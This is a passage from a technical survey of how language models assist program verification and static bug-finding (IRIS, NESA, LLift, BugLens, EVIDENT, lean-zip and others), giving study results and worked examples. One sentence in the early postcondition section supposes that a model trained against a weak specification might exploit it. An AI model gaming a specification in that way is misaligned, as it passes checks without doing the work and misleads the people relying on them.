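The buggy programs, called mutants, were wrong solutions that a language model had written for the same task. Endres and colleagues preferred these to mutants made the usual way, by changing one operator in a correct program, because they thought such changes were too unlike the mistakes people make.

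To see how the score works, suppose the sorting function has four buggy versions, which return the outputs at the top of this table for the test input [2, 1, 2].

| Postcondition | [] | [1, 2] | [2, 2, 1] | [2, 1, 2] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | 0 |
| ordered | accepted | accepted | caught | caught | 0.5 |
| ordered, same length | caught | caught | caught | caught | 1 |
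| ordered, permutation of the input | caught | caught | caught | caught | 1 |

The last two postconditions both get full marks, although "ordered, same length" would accept a program that returns only zeros. The score doesn't reflect this weakness because none of the four mutants makes that mistake. A model trained to satisfy the specification might well exploit it.

In the best configurations, GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for 96% of the problems, and its correct postconditions caught 81% of the mutants on average. They also caught 64 real bugs from the history of large Java projects.

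Passing the tests does not prove that a postcondition is correct. If it wrongly rejects the reference program's output on one input in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

Some descriptions are ambiguous. One described a function that removes duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the programmer wanted [1, 3, 4], but another reader might expect [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. In the experiment, the reference program showed which reading was intended, but in a new project somebody would have to ask the programmer.

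### Adding preconditions

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, found that postconditions which pass these tests can still cause false alarms in a verifier. One example is a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where n must be greater than 1 and not itself prime. The postcondition from the earlier study required the result to be a prime that divides n. The verifier CrossHair then reported a bug at n = 1, an input that the function was never meant to handle. (The postcondition also left out that the factor must be the largest.)

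They therefore asked models for whole contracts. They call a contract sound if, for every input that satisfies its precondition, the function should handle the input and the reference program's result satisfies the postcondition. This is different from the soundness of a verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the contract is sound for all inputs, which is a stronger test than running examples.

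Even so, the precondition "false" makes any contract sound by this definition, because no inputs are left to check. Richter and Wehrheim need the second half of their evaluation to exclude this precondition. In that half, the verifier searches each mutant for an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. With the precondition "false", it would never find one.

A less extreme precondition can go undetected. A contract for the prime-factor function that required n to be even and greater than 2 would be sound, and the mutants would expose the problem only if one of them gave wrong results on odd numbers alone.

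Richter and Wehrheim report that GPT-5 and two other models generally wrote sound contracts that could distinguish buggy programs from correct ones. Verifiers also raised fewer false alarms with these contracts than with postconditions alone. But the evaluation requires a reference program and a reference precondition, and a team that has both has less need for a model to write the contract.

### When a proof fails

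A proof assistant can test a specification that is not executable. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* does this with the Rocq proofs about input-output pairs mentioned in the background section. The study used 164 programming problems, with an average of 756 correct pairs per problem, which the specification should accept, and ten wrong pairs from mutants, which it should reject.

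Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications passing all stages. GPT-5 reached 15.24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 14.63% and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 1.22%. Many specifications failed to compile in Rocq, often because the model had confused two number types.

These percentages probably understate how many specifications were right. Specialists wrote specifications for the same problems and reviewed each other's work, yet Gemini could prove that these specifications accepted all the correct pairs for only 30.49% of the problems. A proof can be missing because the specification is wrong or because the model is not good enough at proofs, and the method does not distinguish between the two.

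The wrong pairs have the opposite weakness, because a specification passes if the model fails to prove that it accepts any of them. A poor prover therefore makes weak specifications look better. The model could also skip the proof if it judged that the specification rejected the pair. Every specification that passed the correct pairs also passed the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to the large number of tests and the simplicity of the problems, but missed proofs could have contributed.

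The correct pairs do catch contradictions. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification for a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification compiled, but for the list ["a", "a"] it required 1 ≤ 0, so no output could satisfy it. In a real project, this mistake would have made the proof of a correct program fail.

### Comparing contracts by hand

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, had people compare contracts with what the models had been asked for. VeriFast is a verifier for C that tracks which parts of memory each function may use. Three models had to add everything needed to verify 303 functions, each given in three forms, one with an English description and two with formal contracts. Of the 2,727 resulting functions, 31.4% passed verification.

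The reviewers judged 87% of the contracts equivalent to the original request, 5% stronger and 4% weaker, with the rest changed in other ways. Of the 116 weaker contracts, 114 came from the English descriptions. About one in eight of the contracts that models wrote from English were weaker than the request, compared with almost none of those they wrote from formal contracts.

The reviewers often disagreed, with more than 275 conflicts over the contracts written from English, mainly because the descriptions were ambiguous. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is easier to review than a set of tests because it is a single statement with an exact meaning. That exactness helps reviewers agree on what the specification requires, but the VeriFast study suggests that they may still disagree about whether it matches the English description.

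Fan and colleagues also repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and sorted the errors into three types:

- Compile errors, such as a contract in the wrong place.
- Practical errors, in which the logic is right but the verifier needs more help. VeriFast may, for example, need an explicit instruction to replace a defined term with its definition.
- Theoretical errors, in which the specification is logically wrong or too weak for the proof. One loop invariant established that an array had ten elements, when the proof needed ten zeros.

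About 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier rather than from faulty general reasoning, so better documentation and error messages could help. But this analysis covers only failed proofs. A top-level contract that is too weak may verify without error, and only the manual comparison would find it.

### lean-zip: a verified library with two bugs outside its proofs

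In a larger program, the parts without any specification can matter as much as a weak postcondition. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is

> For all data smaller than 1 gigabyte: decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's `compress` function produced, while an attacker can send any file.

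*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library in April 2026. The author gave a Claude agent the code without the theorems or documentation, so that it would not assume the code was free of bugs. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes, and found two bugs in about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs.

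The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens uploaded archives. The agents had proved no theorems about this part of the library.

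The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a 23-byte space and can overwrite the memory after it. When the author wrote about the bug, it was present in every version of Lean and a fix was pending.

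The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is good evidence for Lean as a programming language but weaker evidence for the theorems, because the archive code, which nobody had verified, had no memory errors of its own either.

A specification for the archive code could have required it never to request more bytes than the file contains. Trying to prove that would have exposed the first bug. Code that met the specification would also have stopped a malicious archive from triggering the second bug through lean-zip, although the runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs.

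## IRIS: a model that tells a static analyser which functions matter

lean-zip crashed because its archive code used a number from an untrusted file without checking it. Taint analysis is a kind of static analysis that looks for such mistakes by following untrusted data through a program. The data enters at a source, such as a web request. A sink is an operation that untrusted data can turn into an attack, such as opening a file or running a command. A sanitiser is code that makes the data safe, for example by rejecting file names that contain "..".

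The analyser builds a graph whose nodes are the program's expressions and statements, and whose edges show where data can flow. It then reports every source s and sink t that meet this condition:

> The graph contains a path from s to t that passes through no sanitiser.

The analyser needs a list of the library functions that act as sources and sinks. The analyser CodeQL comes with hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but many programs use other libraries. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) uses a language model to write new lists for each project.

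### The pipeline

IRIS looks for one type of vulnerability at a time, in four steps:

1. CodeQL collects the outside library functions that the project calls, and the parameters of the project's own public functions, which other programs might fill with untrusted data.
2. The model receives these candidates in batches and labels the ones it considers sources or sinks.
3. IRIS inserts the labels into a prepared CodeQL query, and CodeQL searches the graph for paths. According to *Less Is More*, the model never writes any query code itself.
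4. For each path, the model sees the code around both ends and a few of the steps between them. It decides whether the warning is real, and IRIS discards the others.

IRIS found a vulnerability in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. The function `isValid` receives text from a user and tries to parse it. If parsing fails, the error message contains the user's text, and the program passes this message to a function that runs any expression embedded in it. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server. CodeQL missed this because its lists were incomplete. With the model's labels, it found eight paths. The model dismissed five, and the vulnerability was among the remaining three.

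### Results against CodeQL

Li, Dutta and Naik tested IRIS on 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects that averaged 300,000 lines. Fifty-five were path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

| Tool | Found, of 120 | Path traversals found, of 55 | False warnings, average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 27 | 22 | 90.03% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 55 | 31 | 84.82% |
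| IRIS with DeepSeekCoder 7B | 52 | 25 | 95.40% |
| IRIS with Llama 3 8B | 41 | 19 | 95.55% |

The last column overstates how many warnings were false, because a warning counted as false unless its path went through code that the known fix had changed. When Li, Dutta and Naik checked 50 of the GPT-4 version's warnings by hand, they judged that 27 pointed to a possible attack. They also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of 30 projects.

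Later results are less favourable. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes all three IRIS developers, compared IRIS and CodeQL on 130 vulnerabilities. IRIS found 35.4% of them and CodeQL 20.0%, but IRIS's average precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 3.1%, compared with 5.5% for CodeQL.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran IRIS with a newer model and also tested two general-purpose coding agents. The table gives their total results across the four vulnerability types in the original IRIS experiment.

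| Tool | Found, of 105 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 |

With the newer model, IRIS produced nearly 50% fewer warnings but also found ten fewer vulnerabilities. Both agents found more vulnerabilities than IRIS with fewer warnings, though the vulnerabilities were already public and the models may have seen some of them in training. On current versions of 12 projects, 97.8% of the sampled warnings from IRIS with GPT-4 were false.

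### A missed sink in a three-line program

A bug-finding analysis is sound if it misses no real error of the kind it looks for. Mitchell and Wang's list of heuristic oracles, whose decisions should not affect soundness, includes IRIS. This program is a simple test of that claim:

```
name = request.getParameter("file")
path = "/reports/" + name
archive.open(path)
```

A user who requests the file `../../etc/passwd` makes the program open a system file outside the reports folder. Suppose `archive` comes from an outside library. IRIS's result depends on the model's labels:

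| Labels from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| `getParameter` is a source and `open` is a sink | correct warning |
| `getParameter` is a source | no warning |
| `open` is a sink | no warning |
| none | no warning |

If the model misses the sink, CodeQL still correctly traces the user's text to `open` but gives no warning, because nothing marks `open` as dangerous. The filtering step cannot fix this, since the model checks only the paths that CodeQL reports.

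The model's decisions affect soundness in IRIS. If the model never labelled anything, IRIS would find nothing wrong with any program, whereas LLMAAM stays sound even with random choices.

Extra sink labels do less damage than missing ones. If the model wrongly labels a harmless logging function as a sink, the analyser raises a false alarm. An extra sanitiser label would be worse than a missing one, because it could hide a real path. IRIS avoids that risk by not asking the model about sanitisers.

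IRIS also missed real vulnerabilities in the experiments because of missing labels. GPT-4's labels covered 87.11% of the sinks on CodeQL's own lists, so it missed about one in eight that people had already recorded. When Li, Dutta and Naik combined CodeQL's sources with GPT-4's sinks, the number of path traversals found fell from 22 to 10. At least 12 that CodeQL had found with its own lists were therefore lost, although the filter or IRIS's rewritten query may account for some of them. This result casts doubt on their conclusion that GPT-4's sinks can replace CodeQL's. IRIS reached its total of 55 only when GPT-4 supplied both sources and sinks.

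IRIS would avoid some of these losses if it added the model's labels to CodeQL's lists of sources and sinks instead of replacing those lists. Adding a source or sink never removes a path, so IRIS would keep every path that the same query finds with CodeQL's lists alone, whatever the model answered, as long as the model did not also filter the warnings. The instructions on the project's website, iris-sast, for adding a new type of vulnerability also include removing CodeQL's definitions of sources and sinks.

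### The case for calling IRIS sound

There is a reasonable argument for Mitchell and Wang's classification. CodeQL searches for paths in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the list, so an idealised version of it would have this guarantee:

If a list names every real source and sink and only real sanitisers, and the graph contains every real flow, the analysis misses no vulnerability of this type.

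The analysis is sound relative to the facts it is given. Ordinary CodeQL also relies on unchecked lists, written by hand, and with them it missed 93 of the 120 vulnerabilities. GPT-4's lists led to more discoveries. In a separate test on 50 memory leaks in C and C++ programs, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave CodeQL a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and the number of leaks it found rose from 3 to 28.

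In practice, CodeQL does not meet even this conditional guarantee. It missed 22 of the memory leaks despite having the complete list. Its graph also does not follow data that a program writes to a temporary file and later reads back. Li, Dutta and Naik had to modify CodeQL to follow data from where a program raises an error to where it handles the error, as in cron-utils.

CodeQL runs its search without the model, but the search starts from the model's labels, so a mistake in them can hide a vulnerability. A mistake in a hand-written list can do the same, but experts can review that list once and correct it for all users. The model writes new labels for each project, and GPT-4 produced about 15,800 labels across the benchmark, which is too many for people to review routinely.

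The path in an IRIS warning is independent of the model, because no label can make CodeQL report a path that is missing from its graph. Whether the path starts with untrusted data and ends in a dangerous operation depends on the model's labels. If IRIS gives no warning, the conclusion that the program is safe depends on both the model's labels and its decisions to dismiss warnings, which the next section covers.

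### NESA: small questions inside a rule-based analysis

NESA, formerly LLMSA, asks the model narrower questions than IRIS but relies on it for more of the analysis. Its users write rules in a restricted form of Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A simplified rule for finding divisions by zero might be

> MayBeZero(y) ← MayBeZero(x), SameValue(x, y)

This means that y may be zero if x may be zero and y can take its value from x. *LLMSA* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads a number `num` from the user and sets n to the smaller of `num` and the number of scores in a list. The program then adds up the first n scores and divides the total by n, which fails if the user enters 0.

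A parser can find the division, but the model has to identify that `n` can take its value from `num`. If it doesn't, the rules derive no error and the analysis misses the bug. Reporting a false connection elsewhere may cause a false alarm.

NESA first uses the parser's facts to narrow down which expressions the model has to consider. Splitting the task this way greatly improves accuracy. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo directly to find divisions by zero in a standard test suite, its precision and recall (the share of real bugs found) were both below 5%. LLMSA averaged 82.77% precision and 85.00% recall on several types of bug in the same suite.

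On the malicious Android apps mentioned in the background section, LLMSA's recall was 78.57%. IRIS with GPT-4 found 45.83% of the vulnerabilities in its own benchmark, but the two benchmarks' programs were too different for a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues presented LLMSA under its new name at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. They reported that it had also found 13 memory leaks in real programs, which the developers then fixed.

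CodeQL computes the paths in IRIS, but in NESA the model also supplies some of the links, so even whether a path exists can depend on the model. Only the derivation in NESA is independent of the model, because the rules derive only what follows from the facts they receive. Wang and colleagues claim only that their design mitigates the model's false statements.

### Questions without a checker

A tool could check some of IRIS's labels. For example, if the source code of `archive.open` is available, an analyser may be able to confirm that the function opens a file. Other labels record whether other programs might pass untrusted data to a library's public functions. A tool cannot check these from the library's code alone, because they depend on programs that it cannot see and that may not exist yet.

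Mitchell and Wang designed agentic interpretation, the framework mentioned in the background section, for questions like this. Another such question is whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the installed version of a library. The framework divides a question into smaller claims, and an agent looks for evidence on each. The framework separately records the strongest evidence for and against each claim as none, weak or strong.

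Mitchell and Wang's main example is a program that handles requests to transfer money. One outside library parses each request and another checks its signature, and neither library's source code is available. Mitchell and Wang made up the libraries and the evidence about them. The table shows five of the seven claims.

| Claim | First assessment | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The parser is safe | weak for, none against | weak for, strong against |
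| The other library checks signatures correctly | strong for, none against | strong for, none against |
| The signature check covers everything the transfer relies on | none for, weak against | none for, strong against |
| The transfer code validates its input | none for, strong against | none for, strong against |
| The whole program is safe | none for, weak against | none for, strong against |

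The agent first reads the parser's documentation and finds nothing wrong. It then sees that the transfer code does not validate its input, so nothing later in the program would catch a parser error. The framework sends the agent back to the parser with a narrower question, and this time it finds a security advisory about a bug that lets attackers add hidden properties to the parsed data. The earlier weak evidence for the parser stays on record.

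New evidence can raise an assessment but never lower it. Each of a claim's two sides can rise twice, from none to weak and from weak to strong, so a claim can change at most four times. The seven claims in the example can change at most 28 times, and they change 11 times. The framework revisits related claims only after a change, so the process must end if the number of claims is finite and every call to the model finishes.

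The conclusion can still be wrong. The agent may misread an advisory and record strong evidence that it can never withdraw in the basic version. The order in which it examines the claims can also affect the result.

Mitchell and Wang also describe a more detailed version with five levels of trustworthiness, from the model's unsupported judgement to evidence that a person or a reliable tool has checked. It records the strength of the evidence at each level, so strong but unsupported evidence cannot be treated as checked.

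When IRIS misses a sink, its warnings don't show the omission. Agentic interpretation could record the claim that `archive.open` is harmless and the evidence for it, so that a reviewer could question it. Mitchell and Wang write that the framework makes an agent's misjudgements "visible rather than correcting them". They had not built or tested the system when they published the paper in 2026, so it was unknown whether reviewers would notice such mistakes in practice.

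## EVIDENT: a model that builds the program to be analysed

In its last step, IRIS uses the model to decide which of CodeQL's warnings to dismiss. Correctly dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. Confirming that a program can write outside an array takes a single run in which it does, while dismissing the warning requires ruling out the error in every possible run. A model's explanation of why the error cannot happen may sound convincing but fail to cover one of those runs.

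*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, which has the model write a small program around the suspect code and leaves the decision to a static analyser. Several other tools let the model decide, including LLift and BugLens, which Haonan Li and Zhiyun Qian worked on before EVIDENT. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a revised version with new experiments followed in October.

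### Models as judges of kernel warnings

LLift looks for places where the Linux kernel uses a variable before giving it a value. *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the warnings of an older tool, UBITect. UBITect's static analysis produced about 140,000 warnings, most of them false alarms. Its slower second stage examines individual paths through the code, but it ran out of time or memory on about 40% of the warnings, and LLift queries GPT-4 about those.

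One of them concerned code that reads the four numbers of an internet address with the C function `sscanf`, which fills in the variables in order and returns the number filled. The code uses the variables only if the result is at least 4, so all four have values by then. UBITect could not establish this because `sscanf` contains loops with no fixed limit. LLift has GPT-4 identify the condition under which the code uses the variables, then decide whether `sscanf` must have set them in that case. LLift instructs GPT-4 to answer "may" when unsure, and dismisses the warning only if the answer is "must".

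Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, the first report on LLift, that "conceptually" LLift would not miss more bugs. That holds only if every "must" answer from the model is correct. For one real bug, the model wrongly guessed from the name `p9pdu_readf` that the function always sets its result. It answered correctly once LLift let it request the function's source code.

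Among 300 randomly chosen undecided warnings, LLift reported ten, and five were real bugs. Li, Hao and colleagues found no bugs among the warnings LLift had dismissed, but five bugs are too few to estimate reliably how often it misses one. LLift also kept all 52 bugs that UBITect had already confirmed, but those were easier because the code used the variable without any condition.

BugLens (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*) uses a language model to assess taint warnings in kernel drivers. It first assesses whether the suspect operation would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the data, then whether checks in the code prevent this. The second step is difficult because a check may work only some of the time, as when a function limits a number to the size of an array only if a configuration flag is set.

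The analyser Suture had produced 251 warnings, of which 24 were real bugs. BugLens with OpenAI's o3-mini kept all 24 and only nine false alarms. People checking by hand had wrongly dismissed four of the 24. A comparison on 120 warnings, 22 of them real bugs, shows how much the result depended on the model. The simple prompt in the table omits BugLens's step-by-step instructions.

| Model | Bugs missed by BugLens, of 22 | False alarms kept by BugLens, of 98 | Bugs missed with a simple prompt | False alarms kept with a simple prompt |
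|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 2 | 1 | 51 |

The detailed instructions helped o3-mini a lot, but they made Gemini and Claude dismiss more real bugs. BugLens with o3-mini had a perfect score in this test but missed 17 of 39 bugs in a later one, reported in the June version of the EVIDENT paper. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later test left out the question about danger and counted every error that could occur as a bug, even one that an attacker probably could not exploit.

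### GPT-5 as the judge of smart contracts

*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, September 2025) tested GPT-5 as a replacement for a verifier. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In each of the 667 tasks, GPT-5 had to decide whether a contract satisfied a property stated in English, for example that the sum of all users' credits never exceeds the contract's balance. Despite the paper's title, this is very different from using a model as a heuristic oracle, because GPT-5's answer is itself the verdict.

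GPT-5 was right on 92% of the tasks and GPT-4 on 63%. But GPT-5 classified 32 of the 341 false properties, about 9%, as true. The table compares GPT-5 with two formal verification tools on the tasks that each tool's specification language can express. The accuracy figures leave out tasks that a tool did not settle.

| Tool | Tasks | Accuracy | False properties declared true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certora | 494 | 77% | 58 |
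| GPT-5 on the same tasks | 494 | 91% | 24 |
| SolCMC | 254 | 81% | 14 |
| GPT-5 on the same tasks | 254 | 90% | 19 |

Certora approved more than twice as many false properties as GPT-5, although it uses no language model to reach its verdicts. Both formal tools simplify Solidity's behaviour in ways that are not always sound, which is a weakness in their trusted base. GPT-5's mistakes were less regular. Many involved integer overflows or contracts that self-destruct and transfer their funds, but it usually handled these features correctly.

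GPT-5 gives only an explanation when it labels a property true, but when it labels one false, it also writes a sequence of transactions that a person can run and that should violate the property. Its most useful results in two real audits were also easy to confirm. Its disagreements with Certora exposed 12 cases in which the English description of a property did not match the formal version Certora had checked. GPT-5 also missed three violations in these audits.

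### How EVIDENT works

EVIDENT leaves the verdict to Eva, the abstract-interpretation analyser for C. Eva cannot realistically analyse a whole Linux driver from the moment it starts, because the kernel around it can be in too many states. It needs a smaller program that sets up the necessary surroundings and then calls the suspect code. Li, Zhou and colleagues call this program a harness. EVIDENT builds and uses it in five steps:

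1. A separate detector supplies the warning. It names the place where untrusted data enters, the path the data takes and the operation that may fail.
2. The model looks up the relevant source code and writes a harness in C. It chooses a function on the reported path, creates the objects that this function needs and calls it.
3. For each input that could affect the error, the model writes `abstract_value(x)`. This gives x every value that its C type allows. The model chooses where to put the command, but the compiler determines the type and so the range.
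4. Ordinary programs check the harness. They look for inputs with a restricted range, and they use a quick run of Eva to test whether the analysis reaches the main points of the detector's data flow. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
5. Eva analyses the accepted harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva shows that the reported error cannot occur there. Otherwise the warning stays, even if the model never managed to write an acceptable harness.

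The June version also describes a check on other values that could affect the result, such as a global flag that decides whether the driver limits an input. The model may not set such a flag to a fixed value without justification. It may still connect pointers and install callbacks, since the harness could not run without them.

### A negative number that becomes 17

The paper's main example is a real bug in an Android audio driver. This is a simplified version:

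```
int items[16];

int put(struct control *c) {
    if (c->value[0] > 16) return -EINVAL;
    int n = c->value[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = c->value[i];
    return 0;
}
```

The user chooses the numbers in `c->value`. The first line of the function rejects any bound above 16, so the loop seems to stay within the array, whose last element is `items[15]`. But `c->value[0]` is a 64-bit integer, and `n` has only 32 bits.

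Suppose the user supplies −4,294,967,279, which is 17 − 2³². This is less than 16, so it passes the guard. The conversion to 32 bits keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², which is 17. The loop then runs up to i = 16 and writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array. A different negative number could make n equal 100, and the loop would overwrite much more memory.

An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug. A model that writes the harness could make the same mistake in another form, by inferring from the guard that sensible values lie between 0 and 16 and restricting the input to that range. The table shows what Eva would then report.

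| Range of the input | Range after the guard | Range of n | Eva's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 | no error |
| −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 | −2⁶³ to 16 | −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 | possible write outside the array |

Each result is correct for the harness that Eva analysed. The first harness excludes the runs in which the error occurs, so its restricted range has the same effect as a false assumption in Quokka's second query. With `abstract_value`, the model does not have to identify the field as 64 bits wide. The width is hard to find because the type is inside a nested data structure that the audio framework defines in another file.

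A harness can also hide the bug without restricting any input. The full version of the function reads a setting through a pointer before the loop. If the harness does not connect this pointer to an object, Eva stops at the invalid read and never examines the write to `items`, so the absence of a warning there does not show that the write is safe. EVIDENT tries to catch this by testing whether the analysis reaches the reported data flow.

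The same method can show that a warning is false. In another audio function, the user supplies a count, and the driver copies that many numbers into two arrays. One constant limits the count and another sets the size of the arrays. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini determined that it had to compare the two constants but did not look up their values, so it kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model wrote the harness, and the compiler replaced both constants with 18. Eva found no possible error, and EVIDENT correctly dismissed the warning.

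### More false alarms kept, but no bugs missed

The October version tests EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers: 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration three times. EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on which of four models wrote the harnesses. It dismissed none of the confirmed bugs with any of the models.

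With a weaker model, EVIDENT mainly leaves more warnings for people to check. In the June experiments on 126 of the warnings, it reached no verdict on 7 with GPT-5.5 and on 41 with GPT-5.4 mini. Twelve of those 41 warnings pointed to real bugs. Eva had not confirmed them, but they stayed on the list because EVIDENT had not shown them to be false.

Some false alarms remain even when the model writes an acceptable harness. For example, Eva may lack the information that a length stored in one field always matches the size of the memory another field points to. It then analyses combinations of values that the real driver never produces.

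Tools that let GPT-5.5 give the verdict were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT with the same model, but they missed 11 to 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs. BugLens missed 14. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because four-fifths of the 200 warnings are false. A tool that dismissed every warning would miss every bug and still be 80% accurate, which is higher than EVIDENT's accuracy.

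For many of the bugs missed in the June experiments, the model found a plausible check and accepted it as sufficient, although the check was incomplete or applied only in some situations. In some runs, the model assumed that the audio framework had already validated the input. Later versions of Linux do this, but the version under analysis did not. EVIDENT would require the model to express such an assumption as code or as a restricted input range, which EVIDENT's checks might then reject.

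### What happens without the restrictions

Li, Zhou and colleagues also relaxed parts of the design to see which ones matter. The table gives the June results with GPT-5.5 on 126 warnings, which included 39 bugs.

| Version of EVIDENT | Bugs missed | No verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 | 7 | 75% |
| Model chooses the input ranges, no checks of the harness | 7 | 14 | 75% |
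| Inputs have their full range, no checks of the harness | 6 | 5 | 77% |
| Fixed rules determine how to build the harness | 0 | 80 | 23% |

When the model chose the ranges, some were too narrow and hid bugs, as in the audio example. Full ranges alone did not solve the problem, because some harnesses never ran the code that the warning was about. The version without checks had the highest accuracy of the four but would have dismissed six real bugs. Fixed rules were safe but usually failed to set up enough of the kernel for Eva to reach a verdict, so letting the model build the surroundings makes the method practical.

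In the October version, four relaxed variants missed between zero and nine bugs. In one experiment, the model received Eva's results and made the final decision. It mostly agreed with Eva, but when it disagreed, it sometimes dismissed a confirmed bug that Eva had flagged, and it removed no more false alarms overall.

### Soundness relative to the harness

EVIDENT's correctness argument has a condition that the tool cannot fully check:

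> For every harness h, if Eva shows that the error cannot occur in h, and h preserves the error, then the error cannot occur in the driver.

A harness preserves the error if the error can occur in the harness whenever it can occur in the driver. A harness that over-approximates the driver would have this property. Eva establishes the first condition even if the model's assumptions about the code are wrong. EVIDENT's checks test for several ways in which the second condition can fail, but passing them does not prove that the condition holds.

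Suppose a driver supports two devices, one with a 16-entry buffer and one with an 8-entry buffer, but mistakenly accepts positions 0 to 15 for both. If the model creates a 16-entry buffer in the harness, Eva will find no error, even if all user inputs have their full range and Eva can reach the suspect write. The real driver can still write outside the buffer on the smaller device. This harness might pass EVIDENT's checks, because the model has to create some objects and choosing a buffer size looks like ordinary setup.

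SLED-IFV, the hardware tool from the section on coding agents, also analyses a simplified design, but its solver first proves that the real component obeys the model's summary. An equivalent proof for EVIDENT would require analysing the driver together with the surrounding kernel. EVIDENT uses a harness because that analysis is too difficult.

The method is therefore generate-and-check with an incomplete check. Eva analyses the harness independently of the model, but whether its result holds for the driver depends on the harness the model wrote. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes outside their checks could make EVIDENT dismiss real bugs. A reviewer can at least read the harness and look for a missing device or an invented limit, which is harder when the model gives only a verdict and an explanation.

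The trusted base also includes hand-written replacements for parts of the kernel, such as the memory allocation functions. EVIDENT does not account for concurrency in the kernel, so the harness would not show whether another thread could change an input between the guard and the input's use.

### What zero missed bugs out of 40 can show

If EVIDENT misses a share m of all bugs, and the 40 confirmed bugs are an independent random sample, the probability that it misses none of them is

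> (1 − m)⁴⁰

| Share of all bugs that EVIDENT misses | Chance of missing none of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 7.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%, so the experiment is compatible with a tool that misses up to about 7.2% of bugs. That is far below the 27.5% that the best GPT-5.5 judge missed on the same warnings. A tool with a 27.5% miss rate would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of missing none of 40 bugs.

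The bound is probably too optimistic for new code. Li, Zhou and colleagues developed the checks while working with the same 200 warnings, so the checks may suit them especially well. The bugs are also similar to one another, since Suture found 39 of the 40, all in drivers for sound and for the i2c hardware connection. If the bugs amounted to only ten independent cases, the upper bound would be 26%. The other detector found only one bug, so the bound for its warnings alone is 95%.

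Repeating the experiment with four models and three runs each shows that the result does not depend on one lucky run or one particular model. But every run contains the same bugs, so the sample is still 40 bugs rather than 480. A better estimate would need confirmed bugs from other drivers and detectors that played no part in the design of the checks.
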